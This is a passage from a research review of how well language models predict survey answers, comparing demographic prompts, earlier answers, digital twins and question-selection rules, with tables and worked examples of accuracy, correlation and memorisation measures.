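In one common kind of error, an earlier answer misled the model. One respondent, a Black Protestant Democrat, had said that "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described them well. The model predicted this correctly from the person's traits alone. When the prompt also included their answer that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well, the model switched to "does not describe me well". It may have just repeated the earlier answer's wording, since the two questions have the same answer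 options. Or it may have made an inference that is wrong for this person but right for most people, because support for the two causes tends to go together.

### Answers without a label in four countries

Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, repeated the comparison between traits and answers on a much larger group and a narrower subject, using an existing survey on facial recognition of 6,076 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 answered as each respondent on three questions about whether they accept the technology in general, in public and in private settings, each on a five-point scale. The models did this once with only the person's demographics, once with only the person's other answers about facial recognition, and once with both. Those other answers covered how often the person had met or used the technology,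 what consequences they expected from it, and how useful and reliable they thought it was.

Predictions from demographics alone were almost unrelated to the individuals' actual answers. Ma measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its size, so confusing "strongly oppose" with "strongly accept" lowers the score far more than confusing neighbouring options. Across all models and questions, the scores were between −0.02 and 0.06 with demographics alone, between 0.25 and 0.42 with the person's earlier answers alone, and between 0.37 and 0.45 with both. As in Hwang and colleagues' test, the earlier answers accounted for most of the agreement, and demographics added a little.

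This comparison overstates the advantage of using earlier answers, though. The demographic prompts gave age, gender, income, education, minority status and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area, but not politics or nationality, so respondents in Beijing and Berlin with the same listed traits got the same prompt. The earlier answers also came close to stating the opinion the model had to predict. Someone who says that facial recognition is reliable, increases efficiency and would be useful at airports probably accepts it.

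Ma suggests the method could capture general patterns of public opinion, but measured only how well it predicted individuals' answers. The paper offers no evidence on distributional match because it does not compare the predicted shares for or against the technology with the real shares in any of the four countries.

### How much usable information answers carry

Accuracy only counts whether a model's top choice was right. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a finer measure that also takes the model's confidence into account. They trained one copy of a model to predict people's ratings with no information about the person, and further copies with demographics, with examples of the person's earlier ratings, or with a written summary of the person's values. They then tested each copy on people it had not seen in training:

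usable information = average of −log(p without the information) − average of −log(p with it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. If a model gives that option 40% without any information and 50% with it, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.69, a gain of 0.22 in natural-log units. The gain is positive whenever the information raises the probability of the real answers, even if the model's top choice stays the same.

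Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the summaries, or value profiles, from a person's examples, describing the values that seemed to lie behind them. The researchers tested six datasets. One was a single Pew poll from OpinionQA with 77 questions and about 10,000 respondents, and the others covered hate speech, toxic chatbot replies, moral judgments, British political opinions and preferences between chatbot answers.

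On the four large datasets, the person's own examples improved predictions significantly, and the profiles kept more than 70% of the examples' information. Demographics generally produced little statistically reliable improvement. Profiles contained more usable information than demographics on every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this exception to party affiliation, which was highly predictive there.

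Another of their experiments helps to explain the exception. They sorted people into a few clusters, gave each cluster one shared value profile, and measured how much information the shared profiles kept. On the Pew poll, two clusters kept 51% of it, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for every person. Opinions in this poll seem to divide along a few lines, some of which follow party membership. Shared profiles worked much less well for moral judgments and ratings of hate speech. A label can therefore look unusually good on American opinion polls, which supply much of the evidence in this field.

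Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate copy of an open model, Gemma 2 9B, on each kind of information, so their results show what a model can learn to extract from each. Someone who can only prompt a closed model may get less out of the same answers. Even with training, the best input was generally demographics and a value profile together. Hwang and colleagues similarly got their best result from traits and answers together.

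### Digital twins built from 500 answers

If eight answers help, several hundred might help much more. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for testing this with digital twins. The 2,058 Americans in it answered 500 questions over three rounds in early 2025. Of these, 14 were on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities such as numeracy, and 34 on economic preferences. The rest were replications of classic psychology experiments and 40 questions about whether to buy a product at a given price. A fourth round, two weeks after the third, repeated 88 of the questions. The four rounds took each person almost two and a half hours on average.

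The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's record without the experiments and purchases, and had it predict those. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, if the person answered 5. On questions with two options, the measure is the same as exact match.

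The twins scored 0.717. People who answered the same questions again scored 0.817 against their own first answers, so Toubia and colleagues describe the twins as reaching 88% of human consistency. Random answers scored 0.592, which is 72% by the same calculation. The twins' score was a little over halfway between the score for random answers and the score for people's own repeat answers. Toubia and colleagues did not test what score demographics alone would have produced.

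On some questions, the twins' answers were also distributed very differently from the people's. In one question, people could take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

### Better sorting without better accuracy

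For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with that person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt. The researchers compared these full twins with versions given only the 14 demographic answers, which included party and ideology, or no personal information, a comparison missing from the earlier work.

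Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's real and predicted answers for each of 164 outcomes. A high correlation means that people with higher real answers also tended to have higher predicted answers, even if the predictions were too high or too low overall.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
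| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographics and all other answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing, but they raised the correlation by about a third. (The correlation with no personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

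An invented example shows how both results can be true. Four people with the same demographics rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they feel out of control of their lives:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | |
| Predicted from demographics | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Predicted from all answers | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.5 |

Both sets of predictions miss by 1.5 points on average, so both have an accuracy of 1 − 1.5/6, or 0.75. The demographic predictions do not distinguish between the four people. The predictions from all answers separate Ana and Ben from Cleo and Dan, with a correlation of 0.95, but they are too high for everybody, so they put the group's average at 5.5 instead of 4. The demographic predictions got that average exactly right.

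Peng and colleagues found a similar real case in a question about feeling a lack of control. Giving the model the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. In Ma's survey, GPT-4o's average error on general acceptance of facial recognition fell from 0.90 to 0.85 points when the prompt contained earlier answers instead of demographics, while the weighted kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.42.

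The measure that matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy needs to rank them correctly, and earlier answers help with that. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, because the predictions account for only about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was lower on political questions and higher on personality questions.

The full twins were also a poor substitute for a sample of people. Their average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten randomly chosen people. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real ones.

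The choice of model does not explain these results. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. The novelty of the 19 studies does not seem to be the whole reason either. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis of these twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

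The contrast with Hwang and colleagues' seven-point gain probably has two causes. First, they scored exact matches, while partial credit shrinks differences so much that a model with no personal information scores within 0.014 of one with the full record. Second, the earlier answers they used were about the subject of the target question. Personality test answers or a numeracy score are little help in predicting what someone thinks of online advertising, however many such answers the prompt contains.

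Interviews may be a richer source than questionnaires. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Bernstein and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each. Simulations built from the transcripts matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. They were also more accurate than simulations built from demographics. But in a two-hour interview, people may mention things the survey asks about. The researchers screened the survey questions for such overlap, though Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot judge how much remains, because the transcripts are not public.

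### The limit set by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no predictor can be expected to reach 100%. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), Ye, Lyu and Tao measured this limit on 68 multiple-choice questions from the repeat round of Twin-2K-500. On the same partial-credit measure, people's earlier answers scored 0.817 against their later ones, and the predictions of GPT-4.1-mini twins scored 0.757.

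The gap of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.10 that Toubia and colleagues found, mainly because the two papers used different sets of questions and averaged them differently. By either figure, the realistic room for improvement is much smaller than the distance to a perfect score. The twins also tended to do worse on questions that people answered less consistently (correlation 0.62).

The twins could score close to the limit without capturing how people differ. On 21 of the 68 questions, every twin gave the same answer. Identical predictions can score well if most people hold similar views, but they contain no information about who disagrees.

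Hwang and colleagues' results can't be compared with an equivalent limit, because the Pew polls in OpinionQA did not ask people the same questions again two weeks later. Their best accuracy of 54% might be fairly close to the highest possible or far below it.

### Dutch respondents and their later answers

Jia and colleagues' study of Dutch panel members is a more demanding test of relevance than Hwang and colleagues' study, because the history and the target questions came from different questionnaires and different years. A prompt was therefore less likely to contain another version of the target question. In the main comparison, the history came from one-off surveys that a person had completed before 2023, and the targets came from the panel's recurring questionnaires in 2023, on subjects such as health, family, politics and personality.

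Each arrow in the table goes from the result with background variables alone to the result when the model is also given a summary of the person's earlier answers and the answers closest in meaning to the targets. Better predictions have a higher exact match and a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Model | Exact match | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.507 → 0.531 | 0.375 → 0.306 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.515 → 0.534 | 0.365 → 0.301 |
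| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.486 → 0.510 | 0.409 → 0.338 |

For all three models, the earlier answers removed 4% to 5% of the wrong individual predictions, but 17% to 18% of the divergence. One likely reason is that differences in people's earlier answers make the predictions more varied, which can bring the predicted share of each answer closer to the real share even when the model assigns a minority answer to the wrong person.

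Background variables improved the distributions more than the earlier answers did. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.530 and an exact match of 0.478. Adding the background variables cut the divergence by 0.155, and adding the earlier answers cut it by a further 0.069. Part of the first improvement may come just from varying the prompt, since the version without personal information answered the same prompt 500 times.

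Predictions matched the real distributions best on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were worst on leisure, personality and social integration, which depend more on how people see their own lives. The models predicted individual answers well when most respondents agreed, but badly when opinions varied or a person's answers were unusual, which is when a personal history would be most useful.

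Jia and colleagues also examined how answers to different questions went together. They sorted the real respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same with the simulated ones, and compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance. The index was close to zero for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.13 for the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 with one type of history. A market researcher who used these simulated respondents to look for types of customer would mostly find types that don't match the real ones, even on questions where the simulated percentages were about right.

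### From individual prompts to a population estimate

Researchers who only want to estimate a population's opinions can still use response histories, by combining the predictions for everyone in a sample. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center took this approach in 2026, building digital twins of its own panel members from their demographics and earlier answers. The paper also describes a privacy risk. In its sample of Pew respondents, the eight earlier answers in a prompt singled out 18% of people, compared with 0.1% for four demographic fields.

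Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, simulated people from ten countries in the World Values Survey. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan, Moldova and Sweden, lie at the edges of a well-known map of cultural values, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The researchers based each simulated person on a real respondent's answers to the ten questions behind that map, rewriting each answer as a sentence beginning with "You". They had the models answer other questions from the survey as that person, then averaged the models' token probabilities over all simulated people in each country.

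They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. For most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted the average national answer better than a country name or a demographic description did. The largest improvements came in countries that are probably rare in the training data, such as Ghana. For the United Kingdom, the simpler prompts already worked fairly well. Similarly, Meister and colleagues found that group examples helped more consistently with foreign countries than with American groups.

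Errors were substantially larger when the prompt contained the raw survey answers as examples than when it contained the written descriptions. The best descriptions also discouraged the model from concluding too much. For instance, a sentence about opposing homosexuality would avoid implying that the person was conservative about everything. Descriptions without such hedges gave worse predictions. Naming the country helped a great deal with raw answers but made little difference with the written descriptions.

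The error measure compares only averages, and an average can be right when the distribution is wrong. If half of a country chooses 1 on a four-point scale and the other half chooses 4, the average is 2.5. A prediction that splits everyone evenly between 2 and 3 has the same average and no measured error, although nobody gave either answer. This mattered in practice because the predicted answers varied much less than the real ones, even with value personas.

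Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction that spreads the probabilities out without moving the average:

new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × k)

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution, which on its own would pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers chose β to restore the original average. This correction brought the distributions much closer to the real ones. They set T for each question using real answers to the other questions, so the correction requires some survey data from people beyond the ten answers in each persona. They did not test whether the simulated people matched the respondents they were based on, and they warn against assuming that good national estimates imply accurate individual predictions.

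## How the gain changes with the number and choice of answers

Most of the studies so far compare a prompt that contains earlier answers with one that contains none. A researcher with a survey archive also has to decide how many answers to include and which ones. A panel member may have answered several hundred questions, and each extra answer costs money to send to the model. The best choice might be to include all the answers or only the three that look most relevant.

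An experiment on how the number and choice of answers affect the gain has to use the same target questions at every count, since some questions are much easier to predict than others. It also needs a demographic prompt as a baseline, because a score that rises between 5 answers and 50 may still be lower than the score with a demographic label alone. Each count should be repeated with several random draws, since a single draw can happen to include a question whose answer nearly reveals the target answer. Random answers and answers to questions similar to the target should be tested separately, because their curves can be very different. None of the studies below meets all four conditions.

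### An early curve for one country

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) plotted an early curve of how the gain for a group changes with the number of answers shown. They covered 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B, open models that are very small by current standards.

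The proposed method adds a small separate network to the language model and trains it to predict a group's answers to some questions from its answers to a few others. The language model turns each question, joined with one of its answer options, into an embedding, and the researchers pair that embedding with the share of the group that chose the option. The network receives these pairs for some of a group's questions and only the embeddings for the rest, and predicts the missing shares. It trains on groups whose answers are all known, with a different random split of the questions each time. It can then take 15 or 20 answered questions from a new group and predict the other answers without further training.

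The network learns from its training groups which answers tend to rise and fall together, while a model given only a prompt has to rely on associations it learned from ordinary text. On groups left out of the training, the network's alignment scores were 7.1% higher than the next-best method's for US groups and 8.4% higher for countries. It also did best with individuals, predicting 18 of a person's answers on a topic from 12 others. Users of a closed model can't attach such a network to it because they can't access its internal embeddings, but they could run the network on another model's embeddings.

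Zhao and colleagues also put the same 15 or 20 answered questions into a plain prompt as a baseline. On US groups, this prompt scored clearly worse than one with no information about the group. The researchers suspected that the format was too unlike the models' training text. Their use of token probabilities to read the predictions may also have contributed. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests, group examples still made token-probability predictions for US groups worse in all six models.

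The curve covers one country, Nigeria, and one model, Llama2-13B. As the plain prompt got more examples, its predictions improved and then levelled off, while the results of the three random runs spread further apart. The trained network improved markedly with fewer than ten examples. The country results broadly followed the US ones, so the plain prompt probably improved from a low starting point, and its rising curve doesn't show that the examples were worth adding.

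The other group-level curve comes from Simmons and Savinov's thermometer experiment, which also used an old model. Extra ratings kept improving predictions for White cells but not for Black ones, so the best number of examples may differ between groups in the same survey.

### Up to 728 answers from German panel members

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a much more recent paper, gives the fullest curve for individuals. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, to simulate 500 participants on 183 questions. The simulations started with 38 demographic items and then added each participant's answers to other questions, 182 at a time. Three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) each ran in four set-ups, with either raw answers or a written summary, and with or without reasoning before the reply. The panel's data licence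 ruled out closed models.

The table averages all twelve combinations. Accuracy and correlation have the same meaning as in Peng and colleagues' study.

| Earlier answers added to demographics | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.687 | 0.289 |
| 182 | 0.686 | 0.335 |
| 364 | 0.712 | 0.421 |
| 546 | 0.728 | 0.501 |
| 728 | 0.739 | 0.507 |

The first 182 answers did not improve accuracy. Most of the gain came between 182 and 546 answers, and the last 182 added one point of accuracy and almost nothing to the correlation. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe the curve as showing diminishing returns, which fits only its upper half.

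In one set-up, Gemma 4 with raw answers and reasoning, adding 182 earlier answers lowered accuracy from 0.748 to 0.705. Accuracy rose to 0.755 with 364 answers and to 0.788 with all of them, the highest in the study.

The extra answers helped most on questions where the model's default guess was often wrong. The researchers sorted the target questions by how well Qwen 3 predicted them with no personal information. Between the demographic prompt and the full history, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the hardest third and by only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where it was already 88%.

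This is the most detailed curve available, but only about 4% of its target questions concern attitudes, values or personality. The rest are mainly about migration, housing, work, income and family, where one answer can often be inferred from others. For example, knowing someone's job and rent makes it much easier to guess their income. Kinzinger and Hartmann also chose the targets at random from the same pool as the history, so most targets were probably closely related to some of the 728 answers. That may explain much of the contrast with Peng and colleagues, whose twins reached a correlation of only 0.20 when given a full record.

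Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, tested much smaller numbers of answers. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model, with extra training for this kind of task, to predict how particular people would rate short texts. Including about 16 of a person's earlier ratings in the prompt instead of one cut the error rate on judging irony from 30.5% to 28.9%. On a sarcasm scale, including about 29 ratings instead of one cut the average error from 0.185 to 0.156. Removing the person's demographics from the longer prompts made little or no difference. However, all the ratings in a prompt came from the same task, so they also showed the model how strict or lenient each person was. Answers to a mixed questionnaire would show less of that.

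### Five hundred answers without a gain in accuracy

In a 2026 analysis of the Twin-2K-500 data, Laurent Florès found slightly lower accuracy with 500 of a person's own answers than with demographics alone (0.757 against 0.765). *Answering the persona, not the person*, which Florès co-wrote, concludes only that the answers did not improve accuracy, because the sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation. That caution is sensible, since Peng and colleagues did find such a gain. The two accuracy figures also don't show whether fewer answers would have helped. For example, 20 relevant answers could have raised accuracy and 480 irrelevant ones could have lowered it again.

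Kinzinger and Hartmann compared two ways of building up the history of answers. One started with the questions on which people's answers varied most, and the other added questions at random. The resulting curves were statistically indistinguishable, so they conclude that the total number of answers drives the quality of the predictions, whatever rule selects them. If that is right, the German and American results are hard to reconcile.

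But neither method takes the target question into account. Suppose only two of a person's 728 answers help predict a particular target. A random draw of 182 answers has a 44% chance of containing at least one of them, a draw of 364 has a 75% chance, and a draw of 546 has a 94% chance. Accuracy would rise with the number of answers and then flatten, although those two answers alone would do as well as all 728. Kinzinger and Hartmann acknowledge that they did not test selection by relevance and that it might beat random selection. The Twin-2K-500 result would also fit this explanation if few of those 500 answers are relevant to the targets.

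### Why three similar answers can match a hundred random ones

In Hwang and colleagues' test, a prompt with only the three answers closest to the target was as accurate as one with a person's traits and up to 16 unselected answers. A simple model of correlated answers shows how this can happen.

Put every answer on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that each earlier answer has a correlation of *r* with the target, and that any two earlier answers have a correlation of *c* with each other. Now add up *n* earlier answers. The covariance of this sum with the target is *n* × *r*. Its variance is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*, because each answer contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different answers contributes *c*. The squared correlation between the sum and the target is the share of the differences between people that the earlier answers can explain:

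explained share = (*nr*)² / (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*) = *nr*² / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

When the earlier answers overlap, the explained share can never exceed *r*²/*c*. If they were unrelated to each other, *c* would be 0 and every new answer would add the same amount to the explained share.

The next table uses invented correlations. The random answers are weakly related to the target (*r* = 0.2) and to each other (*c* = 0.1). The similar answers are more strongly related to the target (*r* = 0.5) and to each other (*c* = 0.5).

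| Number of answers | Explained by random answers | Explained by similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 38% |
| 8 | 19% | 44% |
| 16 | 26% | 47% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |

Three similar answers explain about as much as a hundred random ones. Adding similar answers beyond eight helps little, while predictions from random answers are still improving at 16. So a study can correctly find either that more answers keep helping or that a handful is enough, depending on how it chooses them.

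A language model will not combine answers as well as this formula does. A statistical model can give an irrelevant answer a weight of zero, so the answer does almost no harm, but an irrelevant answer in a prompt can distract the language model. Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant details about a persona, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered performance by up to 30 points on tasks with objectively correct answers. This may be why the first 182 answers made some of the German simulations worse.

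The same formula applies to group examples if groups replace people. A percentage based on hundreds of respondents contains less noise than one person's answer, so a single group example should be more informative. American groups also tend to divide along similar lines on many political questions, which means a high *c*. Both points suggest that a group curve would rise quickly and flatten early, but there is little evidence to test this.

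### Rules for picking the answers

Similarity search is the usual way to find relevant answers. Jia and colleagues tried two versions on their Dutch panel. One counted the words that an earlier question shared with the targets, with a bonus for the same type of question, and the other compared embeddings. Each prompt asked up to 20 target questions and contained the same number of selected answers, along with a summary of the person's whole history. The figures are for GPT-5.4:

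| Information about the person | Exact match | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables | 0.507 | 0.375 |
| Background and summary | 0.521 | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and answers with shared words | 0.529 | 0.315 |
| Background, summary and answers closest in meaning | 0.531 | 0.306 |

Adding at most 20 selected answers improved the predictions nearly as much as the summary had, though the summary could be up to 1,500 words long. Selecting answers by counting words worked almost as well as selecting them by comparing embeddings. Jia and colleagues did not test the selected answers without the summary. They also always set the number of answers according to the number of targets, so their results don't show how the number of answers alone affects the gain.

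Their search also ranked each earlier answer by its total similarity to all the targets in the prompt. This favours answers related to the general theme, so a target on an unusual subject may get no relevant answer. Asking fewer questions per prompt would help, but it would require more prompts.

The answers most similar to a target are often similar to each other too, so ranking by similarity alone can waste space in the prompt. Suppose the prompt already contains an answer with a correlation of 0.5 with the target, which explains 25% of the differences between people. Adding a second answer that has a correlation of 0.5 with both the target and the first answer raises this to 33%. Adding an answer on a different subject instead, with a correlation of only 0.4 with the target and none with the first answer, would raise it to 41%. A diversity rule would therefore skip answers that repeat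 what is already in the prompt.

Meister and colleagues filtered their examples for distinct distributions to stop models from copying, and they did not compare the result with plain similarity search. When a single prompt has to serve many targets, it makes sense to cover each of their topics before adding a second answer on any of them.

Fröhling and colleagues compared selection rules more directly. They used four social surveys from the United States and Germany, six open models and 20 target questions per survey, half contested and half with near-consensus. They gave the models exactly five survey answers for each simulated person, which could be demographic facts, behaviours or attitudes. The rules included choosing the questions whose answers correlated most with the target, choosing those most useful in a random forest, and asking the language model to name the five most important.

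The two statistical rules gave a better match with the real distributions than the model's own choices did, and the differences between rules were larger on contested questions. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the same question first in only 58% of repeated runs.

The statistical rules need people's answers to the target question, which nobody has when the question is new. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using existing data on a similar question instead. Their study measured only how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one, so a different rule could be best for predicting individuals' answers.

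The format of the answers also matters. With all 728 answers, Kinzinger and Hartmann got higher accuracy from raw questions and answers than from a written summary in every combination of model and reasoning mode. The raw version took almost 15,000 tokens per person and the summary about 5,400, but the summary lost detail. For example, one participant chose the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", for getting annoyed when others take their attention away, and the summary reduced this to a statement that she does not get annoyed. Abels and colleagues found the opposite for national averages, using careful descriptions of only ten answers each.

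The order of the answers has received less attention. *Answering the persona, not the person* lists its fixed order as a limitation, because personal values always came right before the target question. Zhao and colleagues designed their network so that order could not affect its predictions. Users of a closed model can't do this, so the practical alternative is to shuffle the answers, repeat the prediction and check how much it changes.

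### Choosing which question to ask next

A researcher who can still contact respondents can ask new questions instead of relying only on archived answers. In adaptive elicitation, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) gives the example of a survey that is limited to five questions but should predict the answers to a thousand. Its model learns from earlier respondents' records, then chooses questions that should reduce its uncertainty about a new person.

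*VISTA* (2026) chooses which questions to ask based more directly on the target questions. It represents what is known about a person's values as a probability distribution and draws 64 possible versions of the person from it. It uses the differences between these versions to estimate how much the answer to each unasked question would reveal about the target answers. It asks the most informative question, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the best question at the start, so some people get more questions than others.

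Choosing questions by expected value accounts for overlap between them, which similarity search ignores. If someone has already said that fuel taxes should rise, asking whether fuel is too cheap has low expected value because the answer is fairly predictable, even though the question may be very close to the target question.

For groups, *Whom to Query for What* (2026) selects both the next question and the members who should answer it, within a fixed budget. It infers the other members' answers from the relations between members. A researcher could use any of these methods to collect answers for a closed model's prompt. But *VISTA* and *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* both depend on models trained on earlier respondents, so they don't show how much a closed model would gain from the same answers.

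### The curves that are still missing

For individuals, the evidence indicates that predictions improve quickly with the first few answers and then level off, provided the answers are similar to the target. In Hwang and colleagues' study, without any traits in the prompt, accuracy rose by eight points with the three closest answers and by only one more with the next five. Predictions improve much more slowly with unselected answers. They can keep improving over several hundred answers if the history covers the same subjects as the targets, as in the German panel, but accuracy may not improve at all if it doesn't. Correlation is more likely to improve than accuracy in both cases.

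For groups, the five-example benchmark has results for only one number of examples above zero. The Nigerian curve suggests that the gain levels off, but it comes from one country and an obsolete model, so the evidence for a similar shape is weak. None of these studies tested whether 20 or 50 examples improve the percentages that a current model states.

No published study gives a full curve of how the gain changes with the number of answers for individuals on a current closed model. Jia and colleagues used recent closed models but did not vary the number of selected answers, and Peng and colleagues compared only demographics and a complete record. Prompt length is no longer the main obstacle. The models of 2023 had room for 15 or 20 group examples, whereas current models can hold all 728 German answers, which take up about 15,000 tokens. Researchers with an archive of survey answers can make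 a rough curve by holding back some questions and predicting the responses from 0, 3, 8, 20 and all of the remaining answers.

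## Tests on new surveys and current polls

Most of the surveys in the previous sections are older than the models that had to predict them, so the models' training text may include published results for the same questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes contamination, where the training text includes the benchmark itself, from memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text instead of generalising from it. A model that reproduces a published percentage will score well, but this won't help it predict answers to a question that nobody has asked yet.

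If a model remembers published survey results, this could bias a comparison between giving it a group's label and giving it the group's earlier answers, in either direction. If the label is enough for the model to recall the result, the earlier answers add little, and the benchmark understates their value. But the earlier answers might also help the model recognise the survey and recall the rest of it, which would overstate their value.

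Splitting a panel's data by date does not ensure that the model hasn't already seen the results in training. Jia and colleagues kept each person's answers from 2023 onwards out of the prompt, but the models they tested were released long after 2023, so their training text could have included published results. A stricter test uses a survey whose fieldwork begins after the model's training ends. Two studies from late 2026 did this. One used percentages for a whole population, and the other used individual histories.

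### Measuring accuracy in respondents

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the size of an equally accurate survey. A prediction is worth 25 respondents if it is as accurate, on average, as a survey of 25 randomly chosen members of the population.

Suppose that half of a population supports a policy. A pollster who asks *n* random people will typically miss the real share by

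typical error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

For an evenly split question, the standard error of a random sample of 25 people is √(0.25/25), or 10 percentage points. It falls to 5 points with 100 people and 2.5 points with 400. A model that typically misses by 10 points on such questions is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people.

Other questions need a more general formula, because a small sample does better when nearly everyone agrees:

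worth = average of Σ real share × (1 − real share) / average of Σ (predicted share − real share)²

Each sum is over a question's answer options, and each average is over the questions. If the real split is 50/50 and the prediction is 60/40, the numerator is 0.25 + 0.25 and the denominator is 0.01 + 0.01, so the ratio is again 25.

Because the formula squares the errors, large misses count heavily. A model that misses by 2 points on one evenly split question and by 20 on another is worth about 12 respondents, while one that misses by 11 on both is worth about 21. Squaring also means that halving the typical error quadruples a model's worth, so an improvement looks larger in respondents than in percentage points.

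### Signs of memory in old surveys

Bang and colleagues tested 16 models. Eleven were closed: GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The other five were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. None used web search, and all but the three smallest stated percentages directly.

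Given only a description of the population, the models' predictions were about as accurate as a sample of 6 to 23 respondents on 961 questions from seven older survey collections. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, but it was worth 345 respondents on the 21 questions from the General Social Survey and only 13 to 79 on the other six collections. Memorised results are a more likely explanation for this gap than easy questions, although 21 questions is a small number. The General Social Survey and European Social Survey questions seem about equally easy, since giving every option the same share was worth about 7 respondents on both, yet Fable was worth only 45 on the European questions.

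The researchers then collected 250 questions from polls conducted in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the models were trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on the new polls, more than on the older surveys, mainly because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model predicts better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so although memorization may inflate some scores on old surveys, it does not seem to determine which models score best.

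A model can't have memorized the results of a new poll, but it may have learned the results of earlier polls that asked the same question. Some questions in the weekly poll described below appeared in more than one report. Fable's predictions were as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on these questions and a sample of 28 on questions that appeared only once. On an evenly split question, a sample of 75 is typically off by about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 28 by more than 9.

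### Half of a poll in the prompt

For the main test of earlier answers, Bang and colleagues used five weekly reports of the *Economist*/YouGov poll of the United States, with 246 distinct questions. They randomly split each report's questions in half, put the published percentages for one half (29 questions on average) in the prompt, and asked 13 of the models to predict the other half. A second prompt was identical except that it left out the first half's questions and percentages.

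Including the list in the prompt increased the worth of all 13 models by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.0. To test whether any recent poll results would do the same, the researchers gave six models 29 answers, either from other pollsters' surveys in the same week or from the same pollster's report a week earlier. The table shows worth, measured in respondents, on the 206 questions from the second to the fifth report.

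| Model | No answers | Other pollsters | Previous week | Same survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 23 | 27 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 27 | 27 | 49 |
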